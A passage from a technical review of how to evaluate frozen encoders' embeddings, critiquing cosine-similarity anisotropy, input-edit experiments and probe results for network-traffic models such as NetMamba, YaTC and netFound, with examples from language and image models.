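### Whether crowding harms a classifier

Later layers can separate crowded flows, although the revised *netFound* describes this as impossible. In its own results on CIC-IDS2017, YaTC is more crowded than ET-BERT (0.85 against 0.74), but classifiers trained on the frozen encoders reached a weighted F1 of 0.98 for YaTC and 0.86 for ET-BERT. F1 combines the share of a classifier's detections that are correct with the share of true cases it finds.

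The main evidence that crowding is harmful comes from an experiment on NetMamba. Beltiukov and colleagues applied a decorrelating transformation to its frozen embeddings, trained a single linear layer on them for 30 epochs (passes through the training data), and compared it with a layer trained the same way on the raw embeddings. Over five runs, F1 rose by 0.35 ± 0.02 on Crossmarket, 0.11 ± 0.27 on CIC-IDS2017 and 0.03 ± 0.02 on CIC-APT-IIoT24. The Crossmarket gain is large and consistent. The CIC-IDS2017 gain is indistinguishable from zero if the ± figures are standard deviations, because its standard error is then 0.12.

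Beltiukov and colleagues conclude that anisotropy directly affects performance, but the gains from decorrelation do not follow the amount of crowding. NetMamba's embeddings are more crowded on CIC-APT-IIoT24 (mean cosine 0.98) than on Crossmarket (0.93), yet its gain on CIC-APT-IIoT24 was less than a tenth as large. On Crossmarket, decorrelation added 0.002 for ET-BERT (mean cosine 0.88) and 0.064 for netFound (0.69).

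Decorrelation also cannot add information if it is invertible. If z = T(x − μ) and T has an inverse, then for every linear classifier on x there is one on z that gives identical outputs. The two classifiers should therefore score the same if both are trained to the optimum without a penalty on the weights. A more likely explanation is that 30 epochs were too few for the classifier on the raw embeddings to reach its optimum.

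Gradient descent can be very slow when embeddings share a large offset. In linear regression, each step multiplies the remaining error along a direction by 1 − ηλ, where η is the step size and λ is the embeddings' mean square in that direction. Training diverges if η exceeds 2/λ for the largest λ. Suppose the offset has a mean square of 99, and the embeddings vary around it with a variance of 0.1 in each of ten other directions. With η = 1/99, 36% of the error in each of those ten directions remains after 1,000 steps. After subtracting the mean, a researcher could set η to 10 and remove that error in one step.

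Three details of the results fit this explanation:

- On Crossmarket, NetMamba gained 0.129 from batch normalization (which centres and rescales each coordinate), 0.228 from whitening and 0.350 from decorrelation. All three are roughly invertible, so fully trained classifiers should have gained about the same from each.
- An unpenalized linear classifier trained with the usual loss has no false optima to get stuck in. A spread of 0.27 between runs on CIC-IDS2017 therefore suggests that some runs had not converged, unless the data split also changed.
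- CIC-APT-IIoT24 has about 56 times as many flows as Crossmarket. With the full datasets and equal batch sizes, 30 epochs would therefore include about 56 times as many training steps.

The paper does not give the optimizer, the learning rate or a check for convergence. Researchers could test whether slow training explains the gain by training the linear layer to convergence on raw, mean-subtracted and decorrelated embeddings, using the same data split and tuning any weight penalty separately for each version. If the gain disappears, slow training caused it. If the training losses match but decorrelated embeddings still do better on unseen flows, the transformation helps the classifier generalize. In either case, the original result is useful to an operator with a fixed training budget, who would do well to decorrelate NetMamba's embeddings first, but it is not good evidence that the embeddings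 lack information.

### When a few coordinates dominate

Subtracting the mean does not help if one coordinate varies far more than the rest. Timkey and van Schijndel (2021), in *All Bark and No Bite*, found this problem in the language models GPT-2, BERT, RoBERTa and XLNet. They sampled 500,000 random pairs of tokens from Wikipedia text and measured how much each coordinate contributed to the mean cosine similarity. In one layer of XLNet, a single coordinate out of 768 contributed 99.6% of the mean.

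They then tested whether such coordinates also determine which pairs count as similar. They deleted the top contributors, recomputed every cosine, and measured how well the new cosines predicted the old ones. In BERT's layer 11, deleting one coordinate left an r² of only 0.046, so the original cosines mostly reflected that coordinate. In GPT-2's layer 11, the top coordinate accounted for 27.5% of the mean cosine, but deleting it left an r² of 0.967, because it had raised all the cosines without much affecting their order. Deleting the top three reduced r² to 0.352.

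YaTC's coordinate 129 accounts for a similar share of the mean cosine as that top coordinate in GPT-2, so its MCC cannot show whether it distorts comparisons between flows. Deleting the coordinate and recomputing the cosines would show whether it does.

A coordinate can also dominate the cosine without having much effect on the model's predictions. Timkey and van Schijndel set single coordinates to zero and found that removing the ones that dominated the cosine in the final layers of GPT-2 and XLNet barely changed the models' predictions. The mismatch was smaller in BERT. Many of the dominant coordinates responded strongly to full stops or to the first position in the text.

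Timkey and van Schijndel also tested how well similarities matched human ratings of word pairs after each correction. Subtracting the mean helped in most cases but not in the final layers of GPT-2 and XLNet, where the dominant coordinates have exceptionally high variance. Standardization, which also divides each coordinate by its standard deviation, worked most consistently.

More recent evidence also suggests that concentrated variance is a better warning sign than high mean cosine. *Anisotropy Decides Cosine vs. Rank Metrics for Text Embeddings* (Parupudi, 2026) compared 19 similarity measures on 19 text encoders and seven datasets. In the nine encoders where one coordinate held more than 1% of the total variance, the best alternative to cosine improved the rank correlation with human labels by an average of 0.055, compared with 0.001 in the other ten. The improvement correlated at 0.95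 with the top coordinate's share of variance and at 0.69 with the mean cosine of random pairs, although part of that gap comes from GPT-2, an extreme case.

Parupudi also removed each encoder's ten highest-variance directions. In the nine encoders, this eliminated 87% of the alternatives' advantage, while removing ten random directions eliminated only 10%. In the other ten encoders, removing the top directions made cosine slightly worse, presumably because those directions carried useful information. The 19 measures did not include cosine with the dataset mean subtracted, so the study does not show how much of the improvement centring alone would have achieved.

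### When training leaves the scale undetermined

Cosine similarity can also depend on how training happens to scale each coordinate, even when the scaling doesn't affect the model's predictions. In *Is Cosine-Similarity of Embeddings Really About Similarity?*, Steck, Ekanadham and Kallus (2024) studied recommender models that predict a user's interest in an item from the dot product of a user vector and an item vector. Suppose two items have the vectors (1, 1) and (1, −1), with a cosine of 0. Dividing the second coordinate of every item vector by 10 and multiplying the second coordinate of every user vector by 10 leaves every prediction unchanged, but the two items become (1, 0.1) and (1, −0.1), with a cosine of 0.98.

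The penalty term used in training determines whether this rescaling is possible. Steck and colleagues prove that a penalty on the product of the two sets of vectors leaves the scale free. One allowed scaling makes the cosine between any two different items zero. A separate penalty on each set fixes the scale and makes the cosines unique, but it is still an open question whether they are the best measure of similarity in meaning. Steck and colleagues expect similar problems in deep networks but do not demonstrate them.

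Bouhsine (2026) replies in *In Defense of Cosine Similarity* that the problem comes from the training objective, not the measure. If training forces every item vector to have length 1, the coordinates generally can't be rescaled without breaking that constraint. Bouhsine claims to prove this for every non-degenerate set of items, which is slightly too strong. Four items at (±1/√2, ±1/√2) still have length 1 after their coordinates are multiplied by √1.5 and √0.5, though some of their cosines change from 0 to 0.5. The conclusion holds when there are many items in varied positions. Bouhsine concedes that scaling vectors to length 1 after training does not repair a model trained without the constraint.

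Training a model with a cosine objective does not guarantee that its embeddings spread out evenly. Parupudi found that a few directions still dominated the embeddings of E5-Mistral, which was trained this way, and that the model benefited from other similarity measures.

Beltiukov and colleagues cite Steck and colleagues when they warn that cosine similarity may mislead for models pretrained with cosine-based losses. This reverses the concern of Steck and colleagues, who warn about models trained on dot products and recommend training with cosine as a remedy. The same ambiguity could arise in a model like ET-BERT, which learned to fill in hidden tokens, if a linear output layer reads its embeddings. Rescaling a coordinate and adjusting the layer's weights to compensate can change the cosine similarities while leaving the predictions unchanged.

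### Alternatives to raw cosine

Each of these measures needs a reference sample of unedited inputs.

| Measure | Calculation | What it corrects | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Centred cosine | Subtract the sample mean μ from both vectors, then take the cosine | A shared offset | High-variance coordinates still dominate |
| Standardized cosine | Also divide each coordinate by its standard deviation | Offset and unequal coordinate scales | Correlated coordinates still count repeatedly |
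| Whitened distance | √[(x − x′)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (x − x′)], where Σ is the sample covariance | Offset, scale and correlation | Magnifies noise in directions with little variance |
| Nearest-neighbour rank | The share of sample inputs that lie closer to the original than its edited version does | Differences in overall scale between models | Depends on the sample and the underlying distance |

Whitened distance is the only one of the four that stays the same under any invertible linear transformation, including the rescaling that Steck and colleagues describe. Its square averages 2d for random pairs in d dimensions, so dividing the square by 2d gives a score of 1 for a typical unrelated pair. Estimating Σ takes many more inputs than dimensions. With only a hundred flows and a 768-dimensional embedding, the researcher has to add a small constant to Σ's diagonal or estimate Σ from a larger dataset.

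Nearest-neighbour rank is the easiest to explain to someone who has to act on the result. A rank of 0 means no other flow in the sample is closer to the original than the edited version is, and 0.5 means half of the other flows are closer. This measure differs from the rank-based one in Parupudi's study, which ranks the coordinates within each vector.

Reporting both measures can also help identify off-distribution inputs. If an edited flow has a rank near 0 but a whitened distance far above that of random pairs, its embedding has moved slightly in a direction where real flows hardly vary. The edit may have produced a flow unlike any in real traffic.

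## Editing one property of the input and measuring the response

Suppose an encoder reads only a packet's length, and another header field has a correlation of 0.8 with length in some dataset. A linear probe can then predict that field through length, with an R² of 0.8², or 0.64. But if a researcher changes the field in each packet without changing the length, the embedding stays the same.

An edit therefore supports a causal claim that a probe cannot. If the encoder is deterministic and two inputs differ only in the edited bytes, those bytes caused any difference between the embeddings. The claim covers only that edit and does not explain why the encoder responded. An untrained network with random weights also gives different outputs for different inputs, so a response does not show that pretraining taught the model what the field means. It also does not show that any task depends on the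 field. Beltiukov and colleagues overstate their evidence when they treat focused responses to protocol edits, together with separable network conditions, as proof that a traffic model has learned meaningful causal dependencies.

### The procedure and its controls

1. Choose a property and list every part of the input that carries it, including copies and totals computed from it.
2. Define the edit, including how far it moves the property from its original value.
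3. Run the frozen encoder on the original and edited versions of each input, using the same layer and the same averaging.
4. Measure the shift between the two embeddings of each input.
5. Compare the shifts with those from control edits.

A null edit sends the input through the editing software without changing anything. It should leave the encoder's output unchanged, but saving an image again can alter its pixels, and an encoder left in training mode can give different outputs for identical inputs. A random edit of equal size changes the same number of bytes or pixels elsewhere in the input. Without this control, a large response to a payload edit could mean only that the payload takes up most of the input. Running the procedure on an untrained copy of the encoder shows how much of the response comes from the architecture.

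The distance to an unrelated input sets the scale, because a raw cosine means little when a model's embeddings crowd together. If c is the average cosine between inputs and their edited versions, and A is the mean cosine of random pairs, the relative shift is

r = (1 − c) / (1 − A).

An r of 0 means the embeddings did not move, and an r of 1 means they moved as far as the typical distance between unrelated inputs. For vectors scaled to length 1, 1 − c is half the squared distance between them, so r is a ratio of squared distances. An r of 0.07 therefore means the embeddings moved about a quarter of the typical distance between unrelated inputs.

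### Header and payload edits in four traffic models

Beltiukov and colleagues edited flows from CAIDA, the backbone dataset, by replacing a field's tokens with others from the valid range in each model's vocabulary. They edited five header properties and the payload:

- sequence and acknowledgement numbers (SEQ/ACK), which keep track of the bytes sent and received
- the packet's total length
- time to live (TTL), a counter that each router lowers by one
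- the flags
- the window size, which is the amount of data an endpoint will currently accept
- the payload

The table gives the reported cosine between original and edited flows, with r in brackets. The mean cosine of random pairs was 0.87 for YaTC, 0.99 for NetMamba and 0.86 for netFound.

| Edited property | Share of tokens, YaTC and NetMamba | YaTC | NetMamba | Share of tokens, netFound | netFound |
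|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SEQ/ACK | 5% | 0.61 (3.0) | 0.98 (1–5) | 22% | 0.99 (0.07) |
| Total length | 0.6% | 0.88 (0.9) | 0.99 (0.3–3) | 5% | 0.99 (0.07) |
| TTL | 0.6% | 0.88 (0.9) | 0.99 (0.3–3) | 5% | 0.98 (0.14) |
| Flags | 0.9% | 0.86 (1.1) | 0.99 (0.3–3) | 5% | 0.99 (0.07) |
| Window size | 2.5% | 0.67 (2.5) | 0.99 (0.3–3) | 5% | 0.99 (0.07) |
| Payload | 75% | 0.18 (6.3) | 0.62 (25–77) | 33% | 0.99 (0.07) |

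ET-BERT reads only the payload, so the payload edit replaced its entire input and the embedding was expected to change. The edit gave a cosine similarity of 0.48, compared with 0.71 for random pairs, or an r of 1.8.

#### What counts as stable

Beltiukov and colleagues conclude that the models generally remain stable under header edits, because for most pairings of model and field the cosine after the edit is higher than the mean cosine of random pairs. This test is very weak, since it only requires r < 1. A model would count as stable even if an edit moved its embedding 99% as far as swapping in an unrelated flow would. Changing the TTL, which makes up 0.6% of YaTC's tokens, moved its embeddings nearly as far as replacing the whole flow with a random one. The conclusion is much better supported for netFound, where r is between about 0.03 and 0.19 for every edit, allowing for rounding.

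Rounding makes the possible ranges for r too wide to draw any conclusion from NetMamba's header results. Its payload result holds despite the rounding, because r is at least 25.

YaTC's cosines for edits to length, TTL and flags are 0.88, 0.88 and 0.86, close to its random-pair mean of 0.87. An edit with no effect would also give 0.87 if the code had compared edited flows with randomly chosen originals. According to the paper, each edited flow was compared with its own original, and netFound's results are consistent with that. The average cosine between edited flows and random originals cannot exceed √A, which is √0.86, or 0.93, for netFound, and its reported cosines are 0.98 and 0.99. Unless the team handled the two models differently, YaTC's small header edits moved its embeddings about as far from the originals as random flows are from each other. The published code could be checked to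 confirm which comparison the team used for YaTC.

#### Shifts too large for ordinary traffic

Some of YaTC's shifts are too large to be a reshuffling of flows within the region that real traffic occupies. If every embedding is scaled to length 1, the average embedding has a squared length of about A, and the flows' variance around it is 1 − A. If the edited flows have the same average embedding as the originals, their variance is also 1 − A, and the average dot product between a flow's original and edited deviations from that average is at least −(1 − A). The average cosine between the original and edited embeddings is therefore at least A − (1 − A) = 2A − 1, so r is at most 2.

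YaTC exceeds this limit for SEQ/ACK, window size and payload, and NetMamba exceeds it for payload. In these cases, the edits must have moved the average embedding, as one would expect if they produced off-distribution inputs.

#### Size of edit and importance of field

Beltiukov and colleagues also conclude that the share of tokens changed does not consistently predict the response, and they infer a hierarchy of importance among the fields. They cite YaTC, which responds strongly to SEQ/ACK edits and weakly to TTL edits. But the SEQ/ACK edit changed 5% of the tokens and the TTL edit only 0.6%. Across all six edits, YaTC's response shift grows with the share of tokens changed, except that the two smallest edits tie for the smallest shift. SEQ/ACK numbers may matter more to YaTC than TTL does, but random edits of equal size would be needed to separate a field's importance from the size of the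 edit.

The same gap weakens the finding about payloads. Beltiukov and colleagues conclude that all the models show a concerning sensitivity to payload, although netFound's cosine stayed at 0.99 after a third of its tokens changed. In their talk slides, they make the stronger claim that models rely on "payload memorization". Memorization would mean that a model had stored particular byte sequences from its training data. Researchers could test for it by comparing how a model responds to edits of payloads from its pretraining data and to edits of similar, unseen payloads.

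There may also be a simpler explanation. If the CAIDA files do hold only packet headers, the data preparation may have filled the payload area with zeros or other padding. The edit would then have put random bytes where the encoder normally receives padding, and any encoder that reads this area would probably respond strongly.

### Edits that produce impossible inputs

Replacing values at random breaks rules that real traffic follows. Sequence numbers rise by the number of bytes sent, so random ones make data appear out of order or missing. A random total length contradicts the packet's real size. Headers also carry checksums, short codes computed from other bytes, and a receiver would discard an edited packet whose checksums weren't updated. The encoder's response then reflects both the new value and the broken rules.

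In *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018) measured how large this problem can be in image classification. They replaced a random 90% of the pixels in each photograph with the average colour, and ResNet-50's accuracy fell from 76.68% to 0.5%. When they trained the network from scratch on photographs damaged in the same way, it reached 63.53%. The remaining pixels therefore held most of the information needed to recognize the objects, and the first network's accuracy dropped mainly because it was shown a kind of picture it had not been trained on.

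Hooker and colleagues recommend retraining the network after removing pixels, a procedure they call ROAR (remove and retrain). To test whether an attribution method identifies important pixels, they remove the pixels it ranks highest from the training and test images, train a new network, and measure how far accuracy drops. They compared each method with removing the same number of pixels at random. Several popular methods did no better than random removal, which a test without this control would not have shown.

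But retraining produces a different network, as Hooker and colleagues acknowledge, and their artificial example shows why this matters. They generated data with 16 columns, all containing the same noise and only four containing any signal, and fitted a linear model. Then they removed columns in the worst possible order, starting with the 12 that had no signal. Accuracy fell quickly without retraining, but with retraining it held steady until they began removing the columns with signal.

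The formula for Hooker and colleagues' data suggests that the early drop without retraining correctly measures what the fitted model depended on, although they treat it as an error of the test. The best linear model gives weight to the 12 signal-free columns because it can use them to subtract the shared noise from the other four, so removing them damages that model. A retrained model can cancel the noise using the four remaining columns alone. Retraining therefore measures what a model can learn from the data that remain.

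Hase, Xie and Bansal (2021) make a related objection in *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations*. They argue that when a researcher replaces part of the input and one trained model's confidence drops, the replacement is unambiguously the cause. Asking what would have happened if the edited input had been familiar is asking about a different model.

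They still consider off-distribution edits a problem, because the response may have little to do with what the model learned. Suppose someone trains a language model to classify single words as positive or negative, then measures each word's importance by replacing it with a mask token that never appeared during this training. Every edited input is then the same mask token. This training did not teach the model how to classify that token, so its output depends largely on its starting weights, the random seed and the training settings. Readers expect an importance score to reflect what the model learned from data.

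To make the edits familiar to the model, Hase and colleagues added a copy of every example in a training batch that kept only a random 5% to 50% of its words, with the same label. Models trained this way lost an average of 0.7 points of accuracy across six text datasets but became much more robust to missing words. The method of removing words also mattered, though less than the training did. The methods they compared include deleting words, substituting a zero vector or a special token, hiding words from the network's attention mechanism, and averaging over plausible substitutes.

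Neither remedy suits a study of published encoders very well. Retraining on edited data would mean repeating the pretraining, and it would no longer test the encoder that operators use. But their argument suggests a check. If several versions of an encoder, pretrained with different random seeds, respond very differently to an edit, the response probably depends more on the seed than on anything in the data.

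### Edits that keep the input realistic

A better approach for a frozen encoder is to make edits that could occur in real data. For traffic, the protocol's rules show how. Each router lowers a packet's TTL by one and updates the checksum, so doing the same to a flow produces one that could have been captured one hop further along. Computers choose a connection's starting sequence number more or less at random, so adding one constant to all the sequence numbers in one direction, and to the matching acknowledgements in the other, produces an equally plausible connection.

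These edits would also help interpret YaTC's response to SEQ/ACK changes by separating two cases that the published experiment cannot. If its embeddings still moved far when the numbers were shifted consistently, they would depend on an arbitrary starting value, which is a weakness in most applications. If they moved only when random values broke the sequence, the encoder would be responding to the order of the bytes, which a security model arguably should do.

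Language researchers use minimal pairs, which are natural sentences that differ in one property. "The dog near the trees barks" and "The dogs near the trees bark" differ in whether the subject is singular or plural, but the verb also has to change to agree with it. Changing only the noun would isolate the property better but make the sentence ungrammatical. Similarly, a network packet that is really longer needs extra bytes as well as a larger number in its length field. A realistic edit often has to change several things at once, which makes it harder to know which change the encoder responded to.

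Editing one property of a whole text requires human writers. CEBaB, a 2022 dataset, pairs restaurant reviews with versions that people rewrote to change the opinion of one aspect, such as the food or the service, while keeping the rest as close to the original as they could. It was designed to measure how much such a change affects a model's output, but researchers can also embed both versions and measure the shift. Edits to other aspects serve as a control. If turning praise of the food into a complaint moves the embedding in the same direction as doing so for the service, the encoder may be responding to general negativity. A paraphrase that changes no opinion would show how much the embedding responds to rewording alone.

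### Detecting an edit from the embedding

An encoder can preserve information about an edit even when the cosine is close to 1, because the shift may be small compared with the distances between inputs but consistent enough to recognize. Rashtchian, Herrmann and colleagues (2023), in *Substance or Style*, tested for this in image encoders. They applied 30 edits, such as blurring, added noise and changes of colour, to every image in a large collection. They trained a small network to identify the edit, or its absence, from the frozen embedding of a single image, without the original for comparison.

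Across six encoders, accuracy ranged from 93% to 98%, compared with 3% for random guessing among 31 classes. SimCLR, which is pretrained to give similar embeddings to differently altered versions of an image, had the lowest accuracy. It was fairly insensitive to hue, saturation and brightness, but the network could still detect blurring from its embeddings, even though SimCLR's pretraining included blurred images.

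A detector can score well on a fixed set of edits by relying on traces peculiar to those edits. In a second experiment, Rashtchian and colleagues trained the detector to recognize several categories of edit, including images redrawn in six artistic styles, and tested it on seven new styles. It identified 86% of the new cases as style changes when it used embeddings from CLIP, which learned from images and their captions, but only 29% with embeddings from MAE, which learned to fill in hidden parts of images. MAE had scored almost 98% on familiar edits. Many of the errors were altered images that the detector classified as unaltered.

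Encoders whose embeddings held more information about edits were no worse at recognizing objects under shifted conditions, so a strong response to an edit is not necessarily a defect.

The same test on netFound, with a detector trained on embeddings of original and edited flows, would show whether the embeddings respond consistently to the edit despite cosines of 0.99. The two versions of a flow would have to both be in the training set or both in the test set. The edits would also have to be realistic, or the detector could succeed by spotting a rule that the edit broke.

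### Retouched photographs of emeralds

Researchers can also measure the response with a probe already fitted to the property of interest. Hackett, Thudumu and colleagues did this with photographs of emeralds in *Pretraining Objective Matters in Extreme Low-Data FGVC* (2026). Gemologists grade an emerald's clarity by its inclusions, the internal marks and deposits that reduce transparency. The team had only 37 graded stones: 21 with no inclusions visible to the naked eye, nine with moderate inclusions and seven with heavy ones.

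They compared four frozen encoders with the same architecture and 768-number embeddings but different pretraining. For each, they trained a linear probe to predict the grade. Then they used Photoshop to add dark deposits to the interior of all 21 clean stones, keeping the outline, lighting and background unchanged. They measured the response by the margin, which is the probe's score for "clean" minus its highest score for another grade:

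m(x) = z_clean(x) − max(z_moderate(x), z_heavy(x)).

If the margin falls, the edit moved the embedding toward a lower clarity grade. The second column shows AUC, the same measure as the AUROC used for the ECG models, averaged over the grades and computed on stones the probe was not trained on.

| Encoder and pretraining | Probe AUC | Average fall in margin | Standard deviation | Stones that changed grade |
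|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised (labelled photographs) | 0.768 | 3.13 | 2.80 | 4 of 21 |
| SigLIP2 (matching images with text) | 0.735 | 4.61 | 2.46 | 8 of 21 |
| MAE (filling in hidden parts) | 0.636 | 0.02 | 1.16 | 0 of 21 |
| DINOv3 (matching its own outputs) | 0.625 | 1.91 | 1.29 | 1 of 21 |

The probe performed best on the supervised encoder, but SigLIP2 responded most to the edit. Hackett and colleagues conclude that pretraining like SigLIP2's most reliably encodes inclusions in a form a linear probe can use. The edits suit the question because they look like real inclusions and change a property experts care about, but the comparison between encoders is less reliable.

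Falls in margin are not directly comparable between encoders, because an encoder with larger embedding values can produce larger probe scores, and therefore larger falls, from the same relative movement. Dividing each fall by that encoder's average difference in margin between clean and heavily included stones would make the figures comparable. The difference of 1.48 between SigLIP2 and the supervised encoder is also uncertain. Its standard error is about 0.81 if the two sets of results are treated as independent, so the difference is less than two standard errors. A paired analysis of the same 21 stones could be more precise, but it requires the individual results.

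The study also has no control edit, such as adding similar dark marks to the background or pale marks to the stone, to show whether the response was specific to inclusions. Hackett and colleagues do not say whether the probe used for this test was trained on the unedited versions of the same stones. With 768 numbers per image and 37 images, a linear probe can fit its training stones almost perfectly. If the probe was trained on these stones, the original margins would be too high, and almost any change to the picture could lower them.

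MAE did respond to the edits, despite its result of 0.02. Its margins varied nearly as much as DINOv3's, with some rising and others falling. Its probe performed only slightly better than chance (p = 0.053), so the direction in which the team measured movement may have had little to do with inclusions, and the embedding could have moved a long way in another direction. The study suggests that MAE holds the information in a nonlinear form, citing an AUC of 0.713 from a more flexible classifier, but the same classifier reached 0.689 on random numbers.

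### Combining alignment with response

Alignment and response can occur without each other, and when only one is present, that often narrows down the possible explanations. In this table, alignment means a high CKA or probe score, and response means a larger shift than a random edit of equal size causes.

| | Embedding moves when the feature changes | Embedding hardly moves |
|---|---|---|
| **High alignment** | The encoder probably reads the feature. Alternatively, it reads a correlate, and the edit disturbed something else | The encoder reads a correlate, or another copy of the feature that the edit left unchanged |
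| **Low alignment** | The feature occupies directions with little variance (for CKA), or a nonlinear form (for a linear probe). Alternatively, the edit was off-distribution | The encoder probably ignores the feature. Alternatively, the feature barely varies in the dataset, or the edit was too small |

In the traffic study, for example, YaTC and netFound both align well with the initial window size, with mean CKA scores of 0.339 and 0.385. Changing the window size moved YaTC's embeddings a long way (r = 2.5), which fits an encoder that reads the field, although a shift above 2 also suggests an unrealistic edit. The same change hardly moved netFound's embeddings (r = 0.07). netFound may infer the window size from other details, because operating systems tend to have characteristic window sizes along with other recognizable header settings. The study ran no random edits, so these responses are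 relative only to unrelated flows.

netFound also aligns well with the maximum packet length (0.372) but barely responded to edits of the length field. Here a second copy is a likely explanation, since netFound receives byte totals separately from the headers. If the edit changed only the header, the totals still gave the original size. Editing both together would test this.

A more demanding test asks whether the embedding moves in the direction that represents the feature. Researchers fit a linear probe with weights w on unedited inputs, then edit the feature by a known amount Δyᵢ in each test input. The probe's prediction changes by Δŷᵢ = w·(hᵢ′ − hᵢ), where hᵢ and hᵢ′ are the embeddings before and after the edit. The slope

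β = Σ Δŷᵢ Δyᵢ / Σ (Δyᵢ)²

gives the change in the prediction per unit of change in the feature.

This test distinguishes two encoders that have the same probe R². For the encoder that reads only packet length, with both quantities scaled to a variance of 1, the probe predicts the correlated field as 0.8 times the length. Its R² is 0.64, but β is 0 because editing the field does not change the prediction. If an encoder instead reads the field itself and adds enough noise to lower R² to 0.64, the best linear probe multiplies the noisy value by 0.64, so β is 0.64. R² is therefore a better benchmark for β than 1. A researcher can also change packet length and leave the field alone. The probe's prediction of the field should stay the same, but for the length-only encoder it changes by 0.8 per unit of length.

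Because β is unaffected by movement in other directions, it can reveal a small, consistent response that a cosine of 0.99 would not show, and it is less distorted by large shifts unrelated to the feature. But if an edit creates an impossible packet, the embedding can land far from those of the real flows used to fit the probe, where the probe's predictions may be meaningless. For window size, researchers could avoid this by using only values that occur in real traffic and changing the related header settings to match. They could then restore those settings one at a time to find which ones changed the prediction.

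## Changing the conditions that produce the input

Some properties of an input cannot be edited directly. To test whether an encoder responds to such a property, researchers produce new inputs under changed conditions, by simulation or experiment, and check whether the embeddings separate the conditions. Network congestion, for example, affects the gaps between packets, retransmissions and how quickly a sender speeds up, but it has no header field that a researcher could edit like a packet's TTL. The same is true of a drug given to cells before microscopy and of the scanner used to image a tissue slide.

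Inputs made this way obey the rules of their domain because a real protocol or cell produced them. But unlike an edited flow, which can be compared with its original, most have no counterpart in the other condition. So researchers usually have to compare two groups of embeddings, and any other difference between the groups can be mistaken for an effect of the condition.

### An emulated network with three settings

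Beltiukov and colleagues used NetReplica, an emulator that sends real packets between servers over a link with adjustable properties. Video-streaming and speed-test clients on one server exchanged traffic with a second server, and a third server between them acted as the bottleneck. The team varied three settings:

- Congestion control is the sender's rule for how fast to send. Cubic speeds up until packets go missing, while BBR estimates the link's capacity and delay and tries to match them.
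- Queue management decides what happens to packets waiting at the bottleneck. FIFO forwards them in order of arrival and drops new ones only when the queue is full. CoDel starts dropping packets once they have been waiting too long.
- Cross-traffic is everything else on the link. The team replayed recordings from production networks, using one profile with moderate traffic and few bursts and another that was heavier and burstier.

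The baseline dataset used BBR, FIFO and the lighter cross-traffic. Three other datasets each changed one of these settings, and a fourth changed all three. Each dataset had about 100 flows. For each changed dataset, the team trained a logistic regression (a linear probe that predicts a category) on the frozen embeddings to distinguish its flows from the baseline flows.

In the revised *netFound*, Beltiukov and colleagues repeated the test on the same flows with two more rival models and new versions of netFound. The table gives the F1 scores from both studies.

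| Model | Congestion control | Queue management | Cross-traffic | All three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| netFound, 2025 study | 0.60 | 0.93 | 0.78 | 0.97 |
| netFound-large, revised | 0.65 | 0.90 | 0.81 | 0.95 |
| netFound-small, revised | 0.64 | 0.86 | 0.79 | 0.90 |
| NetMamba | 0.29 | 0.70 | 0.33 | 0.62 |
| YaTC | 0.48 | 0.51 | 0.24 | 0.47 |
| ET-BERT | 0.41 | 0.68 | 0.43 | 0.46 |
| Pcap-Encoder | 0.00 | 0.68 | 0.17 | 0.59 |
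| TrafficFormer | 0.36 | 0.55 | 0.49 | 0.57 |

The scores for NetMamba, YaTC and ET-BERT are identical in the two studies. The repeat therefore adds models but does not test whether the result would hold for a new set of flows.

#### How high a score has to be

With equal numbers of baseline and changed flows, a classifier that labels every flow "changed" has an F1 of 0.67 for the changed class, because its recall is 1 and its precision is 0.5. Pcap-Encoder's score of 0.00 suggests that the studies computed F1 for the changed class alone, because a probe that labels every flow "baseline" would then score exactly 0.

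If r is the share of changed flows that the probe detects and f is the share of baseline flows that it wrongly labels as changed, then for groups of equal size

F1 = 2r / (1 + r + f), and accuracy = (1 + r − f) / 2.

One F1 score can correspond to a range of accuracies. netFound's 0.97 for all three changes means an accuracy of about 97%, its 0.93 for queue management means 92% to 93%, and its 0.78 for cross-traffic means between 72% and 82%. But the accuracy behind its 0.60 for congestion control could be from 43% to 71%, so that score is not good evidence that the embeddings reflect the algorithm at all. The 0.68 and 0.70 that three rival models reached on queue management are not good evidence either, because they are close to the score from always giving the same answer.

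When all three changes are made at once, the probe can rely on whichever is most visible, so detecting them together should be at least as easy as detecting one, unless they partly cancel out. netFound's score of 0.97 may therefore mostly reflect the change in queue management, and it does not show that netFound distinguishes three separate conditions.

#### Where netFound's advantage comes from

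The revised *netFound* attributes its lead to the model's design, particularly how it combines timing data with header content and processes packets in bursts. The revised model does not read payloads, so they cannot explain its scores. Its lead could also have two simpler explanations. netFound sees far more packets than YaTC and NetMamba, which see only the first five packets of a flow, when BBR and Cubic have barely begun to behave differently. It also receives the gaps between packets as input. A logistic regression trained directly on those gaps, without a pretrained model, would show how much the encoder adds.

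### Why one similarity score fell by 280%

Beltiukov and colleagues also compared average cosine similarities. They took the average cosine between flows in a changed dataset, subtracted the average in the baseline dataset, and divided by the difference between the baseline and the public datasets:

Δ = (c_changed − c_baseline) / (c_baseline − c_public).

Δ for NetMamba under CoDel was −280% because its denominator was small. The average cosine was 0.9940 for NetMamba's baseline flows and 0.9639 for flows within the public datasets, so the denominator was only 0.030. The cosine therefore fell by 2.8 × 0.030, or about 0.084, from 0.994 to 0.910. netFound's largest change was −31%, when all three settings changed, and its cosine fell by 0.053. NetMamba's percentage change was about nine times netFound's, but its cosine fell only 1.6 times as far.

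The fall is still large for NetMamba. Its embeddings of a hundred CoDel flows from one emulated link had an average cosine distance (1 minus the cosine) of 0.090, compared with 0.036 for random pairs within the public datasets of ordinary traffic.

However, an average within each dataset measures how spread out the flows are, not how far one condition lies from another. If FIFO flows formed one tight cluster and CoDel flows another, Δ would be close to 0 even though a probe could separate them perfectly. A few unusual flows could also lower the average a great deal. If 91 of the 100 CoDel flows looked just like the baseline and the other nine had a cosine of 0.5 with every other flow, the average would fall to about 0.91. This difference between spread and separation would fit both NetMamba's weak F1 of 0.70 on the same dataset and netFound's F1 of 0.93 with a Δ of only −11%.

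This also undermines the study's interpretation of positive values. As Beltiukov and colleagues define the measure, a positive value means only that the changed flows resemble one another more closely, but they take it to mean that a model finds the changed traffic more similar to the baseline than the baseline is to itself. A more direct measure would be the distance between the average embeddings of the two conditions, divided by the typical distance between flows within a condition.

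### What else could separate the groups

#### Few flows and many dimensions

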